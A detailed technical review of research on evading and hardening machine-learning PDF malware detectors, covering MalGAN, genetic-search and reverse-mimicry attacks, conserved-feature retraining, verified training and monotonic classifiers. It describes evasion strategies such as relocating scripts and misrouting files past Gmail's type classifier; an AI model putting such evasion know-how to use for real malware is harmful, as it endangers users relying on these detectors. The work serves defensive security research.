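MalGAN uses two neural networks, a generator and a substitute, to attack detectors that use yes/no features. The generator takes a malicious file's feature vector and random noise, and produces an altered vector. The substitute learns to imitate the target detector from the labels the target gives to these altered vectors and to benign ones. The generator uses the substitute to find changes that make a vector look more benign. The attacker has to know which features the target uses, but needs only its decisions, not its scores. According to Tong and colleagues, MalGAN's designers reduced the detection rate of malware detectors from over 90% to 0%.

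Tong and colleagues used MalGAN to attack SL2013, Hidost and the version of PDFrate that uses yes/no feature values. The detectors that had resisted EvadeML, two of them because they had been retrained on it, detected 0% of the altered samples in most tests. The three detectors retrained with conserved features held fixed detected 100%.

This is the clearest difference between the two kinds of retraining, but also the one furthest from real files. MalGAN outputs feature vectors, and Tong and colleagues did not build PDFs from them, although they count MalGAN among the realizable attacks. Skipping that step can matter a lot, since Chen and colleagues' neural networks missed nearly all altered vectors but caught most of the files built from them. The 0% for detectors retrained on EvadeML may therefore be too pessimistic. The comparison is still informative, because both kinds of retraining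 faced the same type of attack on the same features.

### Payloads on unrecorded paths

Fixing the conserved features improved the structure-based detector from 47% to 97% against reverse mimicry, an attack that requires no knowledge of the detector. In the files it now catches, the payload apparently adds features that the benign content previously outweighed.

The remaining 3% is about 11 files, if the test used the 376 reverse-mimicry files that had shown malicious behavior in Cuckoo. A structure-based detector records only the paths on its list (961 features for Hidost). If the payload lies on a path outside this list, the file has the same feature vector as the benign document it came from. Neither retraining nor a better choice of conserved features can help with such a file. The detector would need a longer list of paths or a separate check for unknown ones.

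For the same reason, PDFrate's perfect score on reverse mimicry deserves some caution. A reverse-mimicry file closely resembles its benign host, so a detector that catches every such file may also flag some of the hosts. The version with real values had already lost accuracy at low false positive rates after retraining on feature vectors. Testing it on the unaltered host files would show whether a tendency to flag them contributed to the 100%.

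### The custom attack

The fifth attack exploits a bug in the program that extracts PDFrate's features, so the detector can receive values that misrepresent the file. The version of PDFrate with real values detected 30% of these files after retraining on EvadeML and 100% after retraining on feature vectors. Tong and colleagues state in their slides that, for the version with yes/no values, the attack defeated the conserved features but all detectors retrained on feature vectors remained robust.

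This shows that the definition assumes the extraction program will detect any script the malware needs. A feature is conserved only as long as the program reads the file the same way a PDF reader does. PDFrate's conserved features are especially vulnerable because PDFrate searches the raw bytes for text patterns instead of fully parsing the file. The retrained detectors probably survived because they had also learned to use many other features, which a detector limited to the four conserved ones would have lacked.

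### Changing several features at once

Most of these attacks adapted to the retrained detector. EvadeML, MalGAN and Mimicry+ all queried it, so its high detection rates do not come from files designed to evade an older version. The reverse-mimicry files predate the defense and were not adapted to it.

However, none of the attacks tried to move the payload. The definition of a conserved feature covers only changes to that feature alone. Deleting /OpenAction/JS breaks the malware, but the file may still work if the attacker also makes the script start from somewhere else. The deletion and replacement tests cannot reveal this because they change one path at a time. EvadeML is also unlikely to make both changes, because the objects it inserts come from benign files, not from the malware.

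A retrained detector would probably still recognize a script moved from /OpenAction to /Names/JavaScript, because the move replaces some conserved features with others. Moving the script to a location outside the conserved set would be more dangerous, because the simulated attack used in retraining never removes the original script paths from a malicious vector. How well the defense works would then depend on whether the ordinary training data contain malware that uses the new location. Contagio was the only source of that malware, so its variety was limited. A re-test on newer files followed in 2025.

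## 2020: training with verified guarantees against subtree changes

Detection rates under EvadeML, MalGAN and Mimicry+ measure robustness only against those attacks. At USENIX Security in August 2020, Chen and colleagues presented the first PDF malware detectors trained to be provably robust. For most malicious test files, they could prove that no change within a stated limit would make the detector label the file benign.

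The defense is based on the observation that EvadeML, mimicry and similar attacks all search for an evasive file by combining simple operations, mainly inserting and deleting objects. If no single such operation can change the label, the attacker has to combine several, and the search takes longer.

### Subtree distance

A proof requires an exact limit on what the attacker may change. The limit must allow realistic changes, but if it is too loose, it also allows feature vectors that look like those of benign files. A detector trained to label all of these vectors malicious would raise many false alarms.

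The number of changed features is a poor limit on an attacker's edits to a PDF. In Chen and colleagues' data, editing the /Metadata subtree can change at most 4 features, while editing /Pages, which is equally easy, can change up to 1,195. The researchers therefore introduced the subtree distance, which is the number of subtrees directly under the root that differ between two files, regardless of the size of each difference.

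In the example file from the first section, deleting the script's /Length entry changes only the /OpenAction subtree, so the new file is at distance one from the original. Adding a /Metadata subtree as well makes the distance two. (The paper describes the distance as the number of subtrees left after pooling those of both files and removing identical ones. Taken literally, this would count an edited subtree twice, in its old and its new form, but the paper's own examples count it once.)

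Inserting pages never moves a file more than distance one from the original, because every page is under /Pages. Slides by Chen and colleagues show a malicious PDF that got past Gmail's scanner with 12,188 extra objects, all under /Pages. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also gives guarantees, for executable programs, but they depend on the size of the insertion. Its certified accuracy falls to zero once the inserted content is as large as the original program.

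A limit that allows unlimited pages is useful only if the feature vector stays within known bounds. Hidost's features meet this condition when each records only whether a structural path is present. Šrndić and Laskov (2016) explain that Hidost also merges paths that differ only in repeated parts, such as /Pages/Kids/Resources and /Pages/Kids/Kids/Resources, so adding more pages with the same structure doesn't change the vector. Chen and colleagues considered PDFrate's features unsuitable because its page count can rise without limit.

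### Five properties

Chen and colleagues defined five robustness properties, each allowing the attacker a different set of changes. Their feature set contains 42 possible subtrees under the root.

| Property | Change allowed to the attacker | Cases to check for 3,416 test files |
|---|---|---|
| A | delete anything in one subtree | 15,672 |
| B | insert anything in one subtree | 143,472 |
| C | delete anything in two subtrees | 33,711 |
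| D | insert anything in 41 subtrees | 143,472 |
| E | insert anything in all 42 subtrees | 3,416 |

A malicious file satisfies a property if the detector labels it malicious after every allowed change. For property B, the attacker can choose any of 42 subtrees, so each file has 42 cases. Deletion has fewer cases because a malicious test file has fewer than five subtrees on average. A single case, such as insertion under /Pages, can still cover up to 2^1,195 feature vectors, since each of the 1,195 paths may be present or absent.

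The properties include many vectors that no working malware could produce. Property A requires the detector to label the example malicious even if the attacker deletes its whole /OpenAction subtree, including the script. Tong and colleagues had kept such features fixed so that the detector would not learn from impossible attacks. Chen and colleagues accept the impossible vectors as long as the detector does not flag more benign files as a result. Including these vectors avoids the need to determine which objects each file needs.

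Properties A and B together do not guarantee protection when an attacker deletes one path and inserts another, even within the same subtree. The paper treats replacement as a combination of deletion and insertion and does not define a separate property for it.

Property E resembles the rule that monotonic classifiers follow, which is that adding content can never make any file look more benign, but Property E applies only to malicious files.

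### Training on the worst case

A neural network learns by reducing its loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. A common loss for a malicious file is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives that the file is malicious. This loss is 0.01 when p = 0.99 and 1.20 when p = 0.3.

Chen and colleagues minimized the sum of two losses:

L(y, f(x)) + max L(y, f(x̃)), where x̃ ranges over D(x)

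Here x is the feature vector of a training file, y is its correct label, f is the network, and D(x) is the set of vectors that the property allows. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is the loss for the worst allowed version of the file. Both terms have equal weight because earlier research found that training on the worst case alone makes a network less accurate on ordinary inputs.

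Nobody can try all 2^1,195 vectors to find the worst one. Adversarial retraining estimates the second term by running an attack, which may miss the worst vector. Verified training instead computes an upper bound on the worst loss. Suppose the network gives the original file a probability of 0.99 of being malicious, an attack finds a version at 0.6, the worst version is at 0.3, and the computed bound corresponds to 0.2. The true worst-case loss is 1.20, but retraining would use 0.51 and verified training would use 1.61. Verified training overstates the loss, but once it pushes the bound low enough, no allowed vector can evade the detector.

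To train one network for several properties, Chen and colleagues included all of them in the second term and mixed their cases during training.

### Interval analysis

The upper bound comes from interval analysis, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For insertion under /Pages, each missing path under /Pages gets the range from 0 to 1, and all other features keep their values. Passing these ranges through the network gives a range for each output. The input ranges include values such as 0.5, which no actual file can have, so they already cover more than the attacker can do.

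*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) uses the expression 2x − x to illustrate the main difficulty. If x lies between 0 and 1, so does the result. But a program that computes the ranges of 2x and x separately gets [0, 2] and [0, 1], and then [−1, 2] for their difference, because it does not account for both terms containing the same x. Symbolic interval analysis avoids this by carrying formulas through the network and inserting numbers as late as possible.

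The formulas become harder to carry at a ReLU unit, which passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative inputs into zero. If the input z has a range from l to u that includes both negative and positive values, no single straight line describes the output. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, enclose it between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

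For a range from −1 to 3, the lines are 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the upper line gives 0.75. Such errors accumulate over the units and layers of a network. On average, the two lines removed about 60% more of the overestimation than the earlier symbolic method. Chen and colleagues used this technique to train their networks and to check them afterwards.

### A worked example

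An invented network with two yes/no inputs and one ReLU unit is small enough to check by hand. The input s is 1 if the file has the path /OpenAction/JS, and m is 1 if it has /Metadata. The unit computes

h = ReLU(2s − m)

and the network then computes a malicious score of 3h and a benign score of 2h + 0.5. The higher score decides the label.

| s | m | h | Malicious score | Benign score | Label |
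|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 | malicious |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | malicious |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | benign |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | benign |

A malicious file with a script and no metadata has s = 1 and m = 0. An attacker who can only insert content cannot change s, but can raise m to 1. The second row of the table shows that the detector would still classify the file as malicious, so the attacker cannot make this file evade detection.

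Simple interval analysis cannot prove this. With s = 1 and m between 0 and 1, the input of the ReLU unit lies between 1 and 2, and so does h. The malicious score therefore lies between 3 and 6, and the benign score between 2.5 and 4.5. Since 3 is less than 4.5, these ranges don't rule out a higher benign score, even though the file is safe. The bounds are too loose to certify the file because they combine a malicious score of 3, which occurs only when h is 1, with a benign score of 4.5, which occurs only when h is 2.

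Symbolic analysis subtracts the formulas first:

3h − (2h + 0.5) = h − 0.5 = 1.5 − m

Because 2s − m is always positive here, the ReLU unit passes it unchanged, and h can be replaced by 2 − m. The difference is at least 0.5 for every m between 0 and 1, so the malicious score is always higher. This proves that no allowed insertion can change the label.

Under property A, the attacker could instead delete the script, changing s to 0. The difference would then range from −0.5 to 1.5, and the proof would fail. This time the failure is justified, because the third row of the table is labeled benign. The property still counts the attacker's file even though it would no longer contain its script.

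### Verified results

Chen and colleagues used 70% of their Contagio files for training (6,896 malicious and 6,296 benign) and the rest for testing (3,448 malicious and 2,698 benign). They could parse 3,416 of the malicious test files for the proofs. (Some table captions give 3,461, which is more than all the malicious test files together. The percentages fit 3,416.)

All the neural networks had 3,514 inputs and two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units. The table shows the false positive rate and the verified robust accuracy for each property. The first network had ordinary training, and the others had verified training for the properties in their names.

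| Network | False positive rate | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.07% | 90.25% | 0% | 49.82% | 0% | 0% |
| A | 0.33% | 99.77% | 0% | 89.43% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0.59% | 46.43% | 99.77% | 1.26% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 1.04% | 99.94% | 0% | 99.77% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 2.30% | 18.00% | 92.21% | 9.84% | 99.91% | 99.91% |
| E | 1.93% | 62.68% | 91.86% | 6.12% | 99.21% | 99.21% |
| A+B | 0.56% | 99.68% | 91.86% | 85.28% | 0% | 0% |
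| A+B+E | 1.89% | 99.03% | 99.00% | 58.58% | 88.96% | 88.99% |

The ordinary network already resisted the deletion of any one subtree for 90.25% of the files, so it detects most malicious files even without the subtree that holds the script. This is probably because Contagio's malware tends to have few of the paths that ordinary documents have. That would also explain the network's complete failure under property B, since an attacker can add those paths by inserting pages.

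Training for insertion alone made the network worse at resisting deletion. The network trained for property B had a guarantee against single deletions for only 46.43% of the files, about half as many as the ordinary network. Training for A and B together solved this problem. It also gave considerable protection against deletion in two subtrees, which was not part of the training, but none against insertion in 41 or 42 subtrees.

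In their abstract, Chen and colleagues highlight the A+B network, with an average verified robust accuracy of 92.27%. This is the mean of its results for A, B and C and excludes the two zeros. The paper's conclusion gives 99.68% for insertion and 85.28% for deletion, but both figures are for deletion, in one and two subtrees respectively. The correct figure for insertion is 91.86%, as shown in the paper's table and the authors' slides.

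Some of the verified figures are lower than the proofs imply. Property E allows every insertion in one subtree that property B allows, so a file proven safe under E is also safe under B. The network trained for E must therefore resist these insertions for at least 99.21% of the files, although the separate check for B certified only 91.86%. Interval analysis does not always produce tighter bounds when the attacker has fewer options, which may explain the difference.

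### Attacks within the limits

Chen and colleagues also attacked the networks within the same limits. Their bounded gradient attack picks a subtree, finds the missing path whose insertion would push the network most toward a benign label, changes that path's value to 1 and repeats. The attack succeeds if changes within any one of the 42 subtrees produce a benign label. Comparing the attack results with the proofs indicates how many of the unproven cases are due to loose bounds.

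For comparison, they also retrained ordinary networks on malicious vectors with whole subtrees inserted or deleted. The table lists verified robust accuracy first, then estimated robust accuracy under the attack.

| Property | Verified training, A+B | Verified training, A+B+E | Retraining, A+B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.68% / 99.77% | 99.03% / 99.56% | 98.51% / 99.8% |
| B | 91.86% / 99.97% | 99.00% / 99.91% | 0% / 84.6% |
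| C | 85.28% / 91.04% | 58.58% / 90.66% | 87.47% / 91.42% |
| D | 0% / 0% | 88.96% / 99.21% | 0% / 87.3% |
| E | 0% / 0% | 88.99% / 99.21% | 0% / 94.7% |

The A+B network has no proof under property B for 278 of the 3,416 files, but the attack could evade it with only one of them. For most of the other 277, the network is probably robust but the analysis could not prove it, as in the worked example. The zeros for D and E reflect real weaknesses, because the attack found an evasive vector for every file.

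The retrained network from the first section withstood the attack for 84.6% of the files under property B, but robustness was proved for none of them. Retraining used only complete subtrees, while property B also lets the attacker insert any part of a subtree, so most of the allowed changes were missing from the network's training data. A network retrained on insertions but not deletions withstood the attack for only 9.57% of the files.

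Against deletion, however, plain retraining protected the network nearly as well as verified training and produced fewer false positives. The network retrained on files with one subtree deleted had a verified accuracy of 99.24% under property A. Its false positive rate stayed at 0.07%, compared with 0.33% for the network with verified training. Verified training, the more complicated method, therefore helps mostly against insertion.

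### Ensembles that delete subtrees

A detector can also counter an inserted subtree by deleting it. Chen and colleagues built an ensemble that makes several copies of each file's feature vector, deletes a different subtree from each copy, and gives all the copies to the same neural network. The ensemble labels the file malicious if the network labels any copy malicious. They trained the network on unmodified files and on malicious and benign files with a subtree deleted.

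If an attacker adds a /Metadata subtree to a malicious file, one of the copies will lack only that subtree and be identical to the original file. If the network detects the original, the ensemble will also detect the altered version, whatever the new subtree contains. Chen and colleagues therefore used the ensemble's detection rate on unaltered malware, 99.97%, as its verified accuracy under property B.

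The argument fully holds only if the attacker inserts a subtree that the file did not already have. If the attacker inserts pages into an existing /Pages subtree, deleting that subtree also removes the original pages. The copy then differs from the original file, and the network has to recognize the malware without its pages. The 99.97% figure is therefore less certain than the figures from interval analysis.

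The ensemble also had a verified accuracy of 97.22% for deletion in one subtree, but only 7.43% for deletion in two. It had no verified accuracy for insertion in 41 or 42 subtrees, because deleting one subtree cannot undo changes in many. A second ensemble examined subtrees individually, on the idea that an attacker who changes 41 of them leaves one untouched. Its verified accuracy was 0% for all five properties. The network had learned to recognize particular subtrees from the training data, which was not enough to recognize an arbitrary subtree after further changes.

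The first ensemble had a false positive rate of 0.26%, less than half that of the A+B network. It is a reasonable choice against an attacker who adds a single new subtree, but it provides almost no protection against one who adds two or more.

### False alarms and training time

The ordinary network and both combined networks each missed one of the 3,448 malicious files in the ordinary test. The ordinary network was 99.95% accurate. Verified training lowered accuracy to 99.74% and 99.15% in the combined networks, entirely by adding false alarms.

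| Detector | Flagged benign test files (of 2,698) | False positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 benign files | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2 | 0.07% | 70 | under 1 minute |
| Retrained, A+B | 4 | 0.15% | 150 | 7 minutes |
| Ensemble, A+B | 7 | 0.26% | 260 | 2 minutes |
| Verified, A | 9 | 0.33% | 330 | 11 minutes |
| Verified, A+B | 15 | 0.56% | 560 | 84 minutes |
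| Verified, B | 16 | 0.59% | 590 | 102 minutes |
| Verified, A+B+E | 51 | 1.89% | 1,890 | 84 minutes |
| Verified, E | 52 | 1.93% | 1,930 | 6 minutes |

The A+B network would raise about eight times as many false alarms as the ordinary one, and adding property E would more than triple that number. The false alarm rate generally rises with the freedom a property gives the attacker. Training against insertion raises the rate more than training against deletion in the same number of subtrees, because malware with added content resembles benign files more closely.

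Because the test set is small, the 95% confidence interval for the A+B network runs from about 310 to 920 false alarms per 100,000. The false alarm rates may also depend on details of the training. An earlier version of the paper reports 2.15% for the network trained for C and 3.6% for the one trained for D, while the final version reports 1.04% and 2.30%. All the benign files came from Contagio, so the results may differ on newer documents, such as those Liu and colleagues used in a 2025 re-test.

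Training time is a much smaller obstacle. The slowest network took 104 minutes to train, whereas Tong and colleagues needed six days on two servers to retrain SL2013 on EvadeML files. Training time depends mainly on the number of cases per file. Property B has 42 cases and property E has only one, which is why E takes 6 minutes even though it covers every change B allows. The trained detector does not have to repeat the proof, so it classifies a file as quickly as an ordinary network of the same size.

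### What the proofs cover

The proofs are about feature vectors, so they hold for actual files only to the extent that Hidost's parser, Poppler, reads those files the way the victim's PDF reader does. All the verified figures exclude the 32 malicious test files that Chen and colleagues could not parse for verification, so an operator needs a separate rule for such files.

The parser also affects what counts as a change in one subtree. Šrndić and Laskov explain that when several references lead to the same object, Hidost follows only the first one it reaches and treats the others as end points. A new reference in one subtree can therefore remove paths from another, so a single insertion can change the feature vector in two subtrees and may produce a vector outside property B.

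The deletion properties cover a case that conserved features handle poorly. If an attacker moves a script from /OpenAction to a place whose path is not among the 3,514 features, the resulting vector is the same as if the attacker had deleted the script. Property A includes this vector, so the network still classifies the file as malicious if the file has a proof for A. If the new path is among the features, the move combines a deletion with an insertion, and separate proofs for A and B do not cover it.

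Each proof also covers only one known malicious file. The verified accuracy of 91.86% means that 3,138 test files have a proof. It predicts the share for future malware only if that malware resembles Contagio's. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) point out that malware changes over time and that an attacker can deliberately choose a starting file that the guarantee does not cover. None of the five properties applies to attacks that start from a benign file.

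Their 2021 method therefore proves properties for all possible inputs. A program searches for a pair of inputs for which the classifier violates a property. If it finds one, training continues with the added requirement that the classifier satisfy the property for that pair. This repeats until the program finds no violations. In a test on Twitter spam accounts, enforcing five such properties lowered the classifier's detection rate by 5.4 percentage points and raised its false positive rate by 0.1 points. The researchers also tested the method on spam links and on websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency, but not on PDFs.

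More recently, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, proposed building the guarantee into the detector's structure, so that it does not depend on how well training succeeds. They also prove that every robust detector can be broken down into a particular structure, which their ERDALT framework uses to train detectors that are robust in tests but have no formal guarantee. They report only a limited drop in detection performance.

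## 2020: attacks beyond the verified bounds

The proofs for the A+B network cover an attacker who only inserts content into one subtree of a malicious file, or only deletes content from one. A real attacker can do both, in any number of subtrees. In the same 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues therefore ran five attacks without these limits. Their targets included the verified networks, networks with ordinary training or retraining, and monotonic classifiers, which they considered the most closely related earlier defense.

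### Monotonic classifiers

In a monotonic classifier, raising the value of a feature can never lower the malicious score. For a classifier f and any two feature vectors x and x′,

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x_i ≤ x′_i for every feature i

For a detector that adds up weights, this means that no weight can be negative. Adding a /Metadata subtree to a malicious PDF then either raises its score or leaves it unchanged, so mimicry by insertion cannot work. The disadvantage is that metadata and other content typical of harmless documents no longer count in a benign file's favor.

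Incer, Theodorides and colleagues proposed this defense for Windows programs in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). They first sorted the features by which changes are easy for an attacker to make. An attacker can easily remove Microsoft's digital signature from a program but can't easily get one for malware, so the feature is 1 if the signature is missing. They dropped features that an attacker can easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They also merged features that an attacker could swap for each other, such as those for the two ways a program can load the same library function.

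Incer and colleagues' monotonic classifier detected an average of 61.9% of the malware across five test dates, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary classifier, both at a false positive rate of about 1%. They call this 13-point difference the "cost of security". However, the monotonic classifier also had only about half of the features, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from monotonicity. Flagging a program if either classifier flagged it restored detection to 73%. An attacker using any of the easy changes still could not get 56% of the malware past this combination.

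Chen and colleagues trained four monotonic classifiers on the 3,514 Hidost features of their neural networks. Each combined between 10 and 2,000 small decision trees. Their false positive rates were 1.78% to 1.89%, about three times that of the A+B network. Their verified robust accuracy was about 99% for insertion into any number of subtrees, but only 5.74% to 8.78% for deletion in one subtree and 0% for deletion in two. (The 99% is the overall accuracy on malicious and benign files. Judging by the published false positive rate, the model with 100 trees detected about 99.7% of the malicious test files, and no insertion can lower their scores.)

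The low figures for deletion reflect a real weakness rather than loose bounds. The researchers deleted each whole subtree in turn, and for more than 90% of the files at least one deletion led to a benign label. The ordinary network was proven robust to such deletions for 90.25% of the files. It can treat the absence of typical benign content as suspicious, which a monotonic model cannot do. Once the script is gone, a monotonic model has little evidence left for flagging the file. Microsoft describes the same limit, noting that an attacker has to remove malicious features to evade a monotonic model.

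Later work has mainly tried to reduce the loss of accuracy. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) developed a monotonic detector for Android apps that reads each feature as text, so it can use features that never occurred in the training data. None of the five types of attack they tested evaded it, and under attack it had the best balance of detection and false alarms among the detectors they compared. But the study covered only attacks that add content, not attacks that remove it.

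### Gradient attacks without limits

The unrestricted gradient attack could insert or delete any feature. After up to 200,000 iterations, the A+B network still detected 7.38% of the altered vectors, and no other network detected more than 0.6%. Every file evaded the ordinary network after at most 19 feature changes and the A+B+E network after at most 68.

Chen and colleagues present the 7.38% as evidence that verified training also helps against attackers outside the bounds. But their attack for property E had already evaded the A+B network with every file using only insertions, and an unrestricted attacker can make the same insertions, so the true share of files that withstand unlimited changes to the feature vector is 0%. The unrestricted attack probably missed some evasive vectors because it picks the change that looks best at each step and can get stuck. Against the A+B network, it made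 no progress after the first 60 iterations.

The researchers then built PDFs from the evasive vectors of the 495 malicious files whose network activity their sandbox could recognize. To limit unintended changes, they inserted the benign objects with the fewest children. They extracted each new PDF's features again, ran the detector on them, and checked in the sandbox whether the PDF was still malicious.

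| Detector | Altered vectors detected | Rebuilt PDFs detected | Rebuilt PDFs detected or no longer malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 28.48% | 98.78% |
| Retrained, A+B | 0.6% | 39.39% | 100% |
| Verified, C | 0% | 5.86% | 74.55% |
| Verified, A+B | 7.38% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Verified, A+B+E | 0% | 40.61% | 87.88% |
| Average of 13 networks | 0.62% | 35.23% | 94.25% |

The attack lost much of its effect when the PDFs were rebuilt. Rebuilding often changed features that the attack had not meant to change, which raised the average detection rate from 0.62% to 35.23%. Most of the PDFs that still evaded detection had lost their malicious function. The 94.25% average counts these harmless files as well as the detected ones, so about 6% of the rebuilt files were both evasive and malicious.

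The last column mainly shows how often the exploit happened to survive, because the attack had no reason to preserve it. The ordinary network's lower count, 6 successful evasions out of 495 compared with 60 for the A+B+E network, is therefore not good evidence that it is more robust. A later attack that checked its files in the sandbox evaded the ordinary network with all 495.

### Finding the fewest changes

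Decision trees have no gradient for an attack to follow, so Chen and colleagues tested the monotonic models with the integer-programming attack that Kantchelian and colleagues had developed for tree ensembles. The attack represents the branches and end points of all the trees as equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then looks for the vector that gets a benign label with the fewest changes to the original.

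The attack evaded all four models with all 3,416 files. Six changes were always enough for the model with 10 trees, and two deletions were enough for a tenth of the files. The models with more trees required up to 15 changes, but adding trees beyond 100 made no difference.

None of the PDFs built from these vectors was still malicious, because the solver had deleted the exploit. Evading a monotonic model always requires removing features, and removing the script's features is likely to lower the score most. The attack therefore proves that evasive vectors exist, but not that working malware could produce them.

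Chen and colleagues also use the result to compare the two defenses. With 15 feature changes allowed, the monotonic models detected none of the altered vectors, while the A+B network detected 10.54%. However, the attack on the monotonic models used a solver that searches for the smallest possible change, while the A+B network faced a gradient attack that can make more changes than necessary. The A+B network's advantage may come from the weaker attack.

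### Genetic search on real files

The third attack was an improved version of EvadeML's genetic search. Many of the original program's insertions had no effect on the Hidost features, so Chen and colleagues made the new version choose objects that would change those features. They also kept a wider variety of files in each generation so that the search wouldn't settle too early on one approach.

They repeated the search on the 495 files until it had found an evasive version of each. The table gives the number of edits to the PDF (each inserting, deleting or replacing one object) and the number of changed features.

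| Detector | False positive rate | Most edits needed for any file | Fewest features changed | Most features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 2 | 49 | 133 |
| Retrained, A+B | 0.15% | 6 | 39 | 252 |
| Ensemble, A+B | 0.26% | 7 | 134 | 300 |
| Verified, A+B | 0.56% | 43 | 159 | 475 |

All four detectors failed on every file, but the A+B network took considerably more edits to evade. One edit was enough for 99.6% of the files to evade the ordinary network. Against the A+B network, the median was 11 edits, and only 63% of the files evaded it within 15. This fits the idea behind verified training, since most files have a proof that no single insertion or deletion can change the label. For changes in a single subtree, the ensemble had proofs for more files than the A+B network under insertion and slightly fewer under deletion. But it had almost none for deletion in two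 subtrees, which may explain why seven edits were enough to evade it.

This version of the search was ineffective against the monotonic models and the A+B+E network. Deletions helped, but they sometimes removed the exploit, which made the variant useless.

### Reverse mimicry

Chen and colleagues also tested an attack outside all five properties. They identified suspicious objects in their malicious files and injected them into a benign PDF, apparently the same one each time. The resulting PDF still behaved maliciously in 250 cases. In others, the exploit stopped working because it depended on objects left in the original file.

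The ordinary network, the retrained A+B network, the ensemble and the verified A+B network detected none of the 250 files. The monotonic model with 100 trees detected 48.8%, and the A+B+E network detected 50.8%. This difference of five files is too small to show that either model is better. Both have false positive rates of nearly 2%.

Monotonicity helps here because benign content cannot lower the score, so a combined file scores at least as high as the injected objects would on their own. The files that evaded the monotonic model therefore contained too few features that it had learned to treat as malicious. Property E works similarly, but only for insertions into known malicious files. It would cover a reverse-mimicry file that kept every feature of the original malware, but the injected objects were only part of each original malicious file.

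Tong and colleagues had reported a 97% detection rate for a structure-based detector retrained with conserved features. Their test used published files that repeat the same payloads in many benign documents, while Chen and colleagues used many payloads, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Adaptive attacks

For the three models that had held up best, the researchers designed new versions of the genetic search with each defense in mind.

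The attack on the monotonic model moves the exploit to another place from which a PDF can start a script. This removes the old path as evidence, and the new path helps the detector only if it has learned to associate that path with malware. One move reduced the detection rate of the model with 100 trees from nearly 100% to 29.7%, and up to ten feature changes reduced it to zero.

This shows that relocating the exploit can work on real files, but Chen and colleagues did not test it on Tong and colleagues' detectors with conserved features.

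The monotonic model might also have done better with different features. Incer and colleagues had merged features that an attacker could exchange, but Hidost has a separate path for each location of a script. A single feature for a script that starts from any known location would not change when an attacker moved the script between those locations. According to Gimenez and colleagues, a monotonic classifier is robust if the attacker can only increase its features. Hidost's script paths do not meet this condition, so the experiment tested a monotonic classifier without the careful choice of features that was half of the original proposal. Merging these paths might raise the false positive rate, however, since harmless documents contain scripts too.

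According to Chen and colleagues, relocating the exploit is ineffective against the A+B network because the network's verified properties cover insertion and deletion. However, separate proofs for insertion and deletion do not rule out a move that combines the two. The properties cover changes to only one subtree at a time, so their attack on the network spread its insertions and deletions over different subtrees. It lowered the median number of edits from 11 to 8, but the median number of changed features rose from 228 to 289.

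They combined both methods to attack the A+B+E network. After three weeks, the search had found evasive versions of 56% of the files, using up to 14 edits, and had stopped making progress.

### What evasion costs an attacker

Chen and colleagues state in their slides that unbounded attackers can always evade the classifier, and that the defense is meant to make evasion harder. They report in their abstract that attackers need up to 21 times more edits. This figure comes from comparing the 43 edits needed for the most difficult file with the 2 needed against the ordinary network. For a typical file, the adaptive attack needed 8 edits instead of 1.

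The number of edits measures an attacker's effort only indirectly, because a program makes the edits automatically and the time goes into testing the variants. The improved genetic search took between three days and two weeks per detector on one desktop computer, or roughly 9 to 41 minutes per file. An attacker who sends the same attachment to many people may need only one file that evades detection. Reusing successful sequences of edits, as the original EvadeML does, could also reduce the average time per file.

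Counting changed features is even less informative, since inserting pages once can change hundreds of them. The adaptive attack on the A+B network needed fewer edits than the original attack but changed more features, so evasion had become easier by one measure and harder by the other. Neither measure accounts for the risk that a deletion breaks the exploit.

Access to the detector is probably a more important constraint on the attacker. The genetic search needs a score for every working variant, which can mean up to 960 scores per file in one round. An operator who hides the scores and limits the number of queries makes a longer search much harder, so the extra edits required by the A+B network could matter a lot. They matter less if the attacker has a copy of the detector, and anyone can get a copy of these models because Chen and colleagues published them with the code.

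Incer and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which a classifier is insecure if an attacker has any easy and inexpensive change that evades it. They hope to raise the cost of evasion enough to make attacks unprofitable. The monotonic model for PDFs fails this test because moving the script once usually evades it. The A+B network passes only if a search lasting less than an hour counts as expensive. Without data on what attackers earn or how many queries real services allow, the experiments cannot show whether the defense would deter anyone.

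An attacker may also avoid the detector altogether. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines Gmail, where a neural network called Magika identifies a file's type and helps determine which specialized malware detector scans it. The researchers changed a handful of bytes in common types of files, including PDFs, and caused Magika to send them to the wrong detector. The PDF detector then never scans the malicious PDF, so it doesn't matter how hard that detector is to evade.

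### What the stalled search shows

The 44% for the A+B+E network is an estimated robust accuracy, so it applies only to this attack. Chen and colleagues attribute the stall to premature convergence, which means that the surviving variants in a genetic search have become so similar that further changes produce nothing new. They write that the attack needs improvement to evade the network completely. A search that started from different variants or accepted temporary losses in score might succeed with more files.

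The unrestricted gradient attack is another reason not to treat the remaining files as safe. It found an evasive vector for every file, and 60 of the 495 PDFs built from these vectors still worked as malware. The paper does not report whether any of those 60 came from the files on which the genetic search failed.

Still, the stall is some evidence that the defense works. The same type of search had gotten every file past four other detectors in at most two weeks, but an attack designed for the A+B+E network got only slightly more than half of the files past it in three weeks. For most files, the proofs rule out evasion by insertion alone, so the attacker has to use deletions, which often break the exploit.

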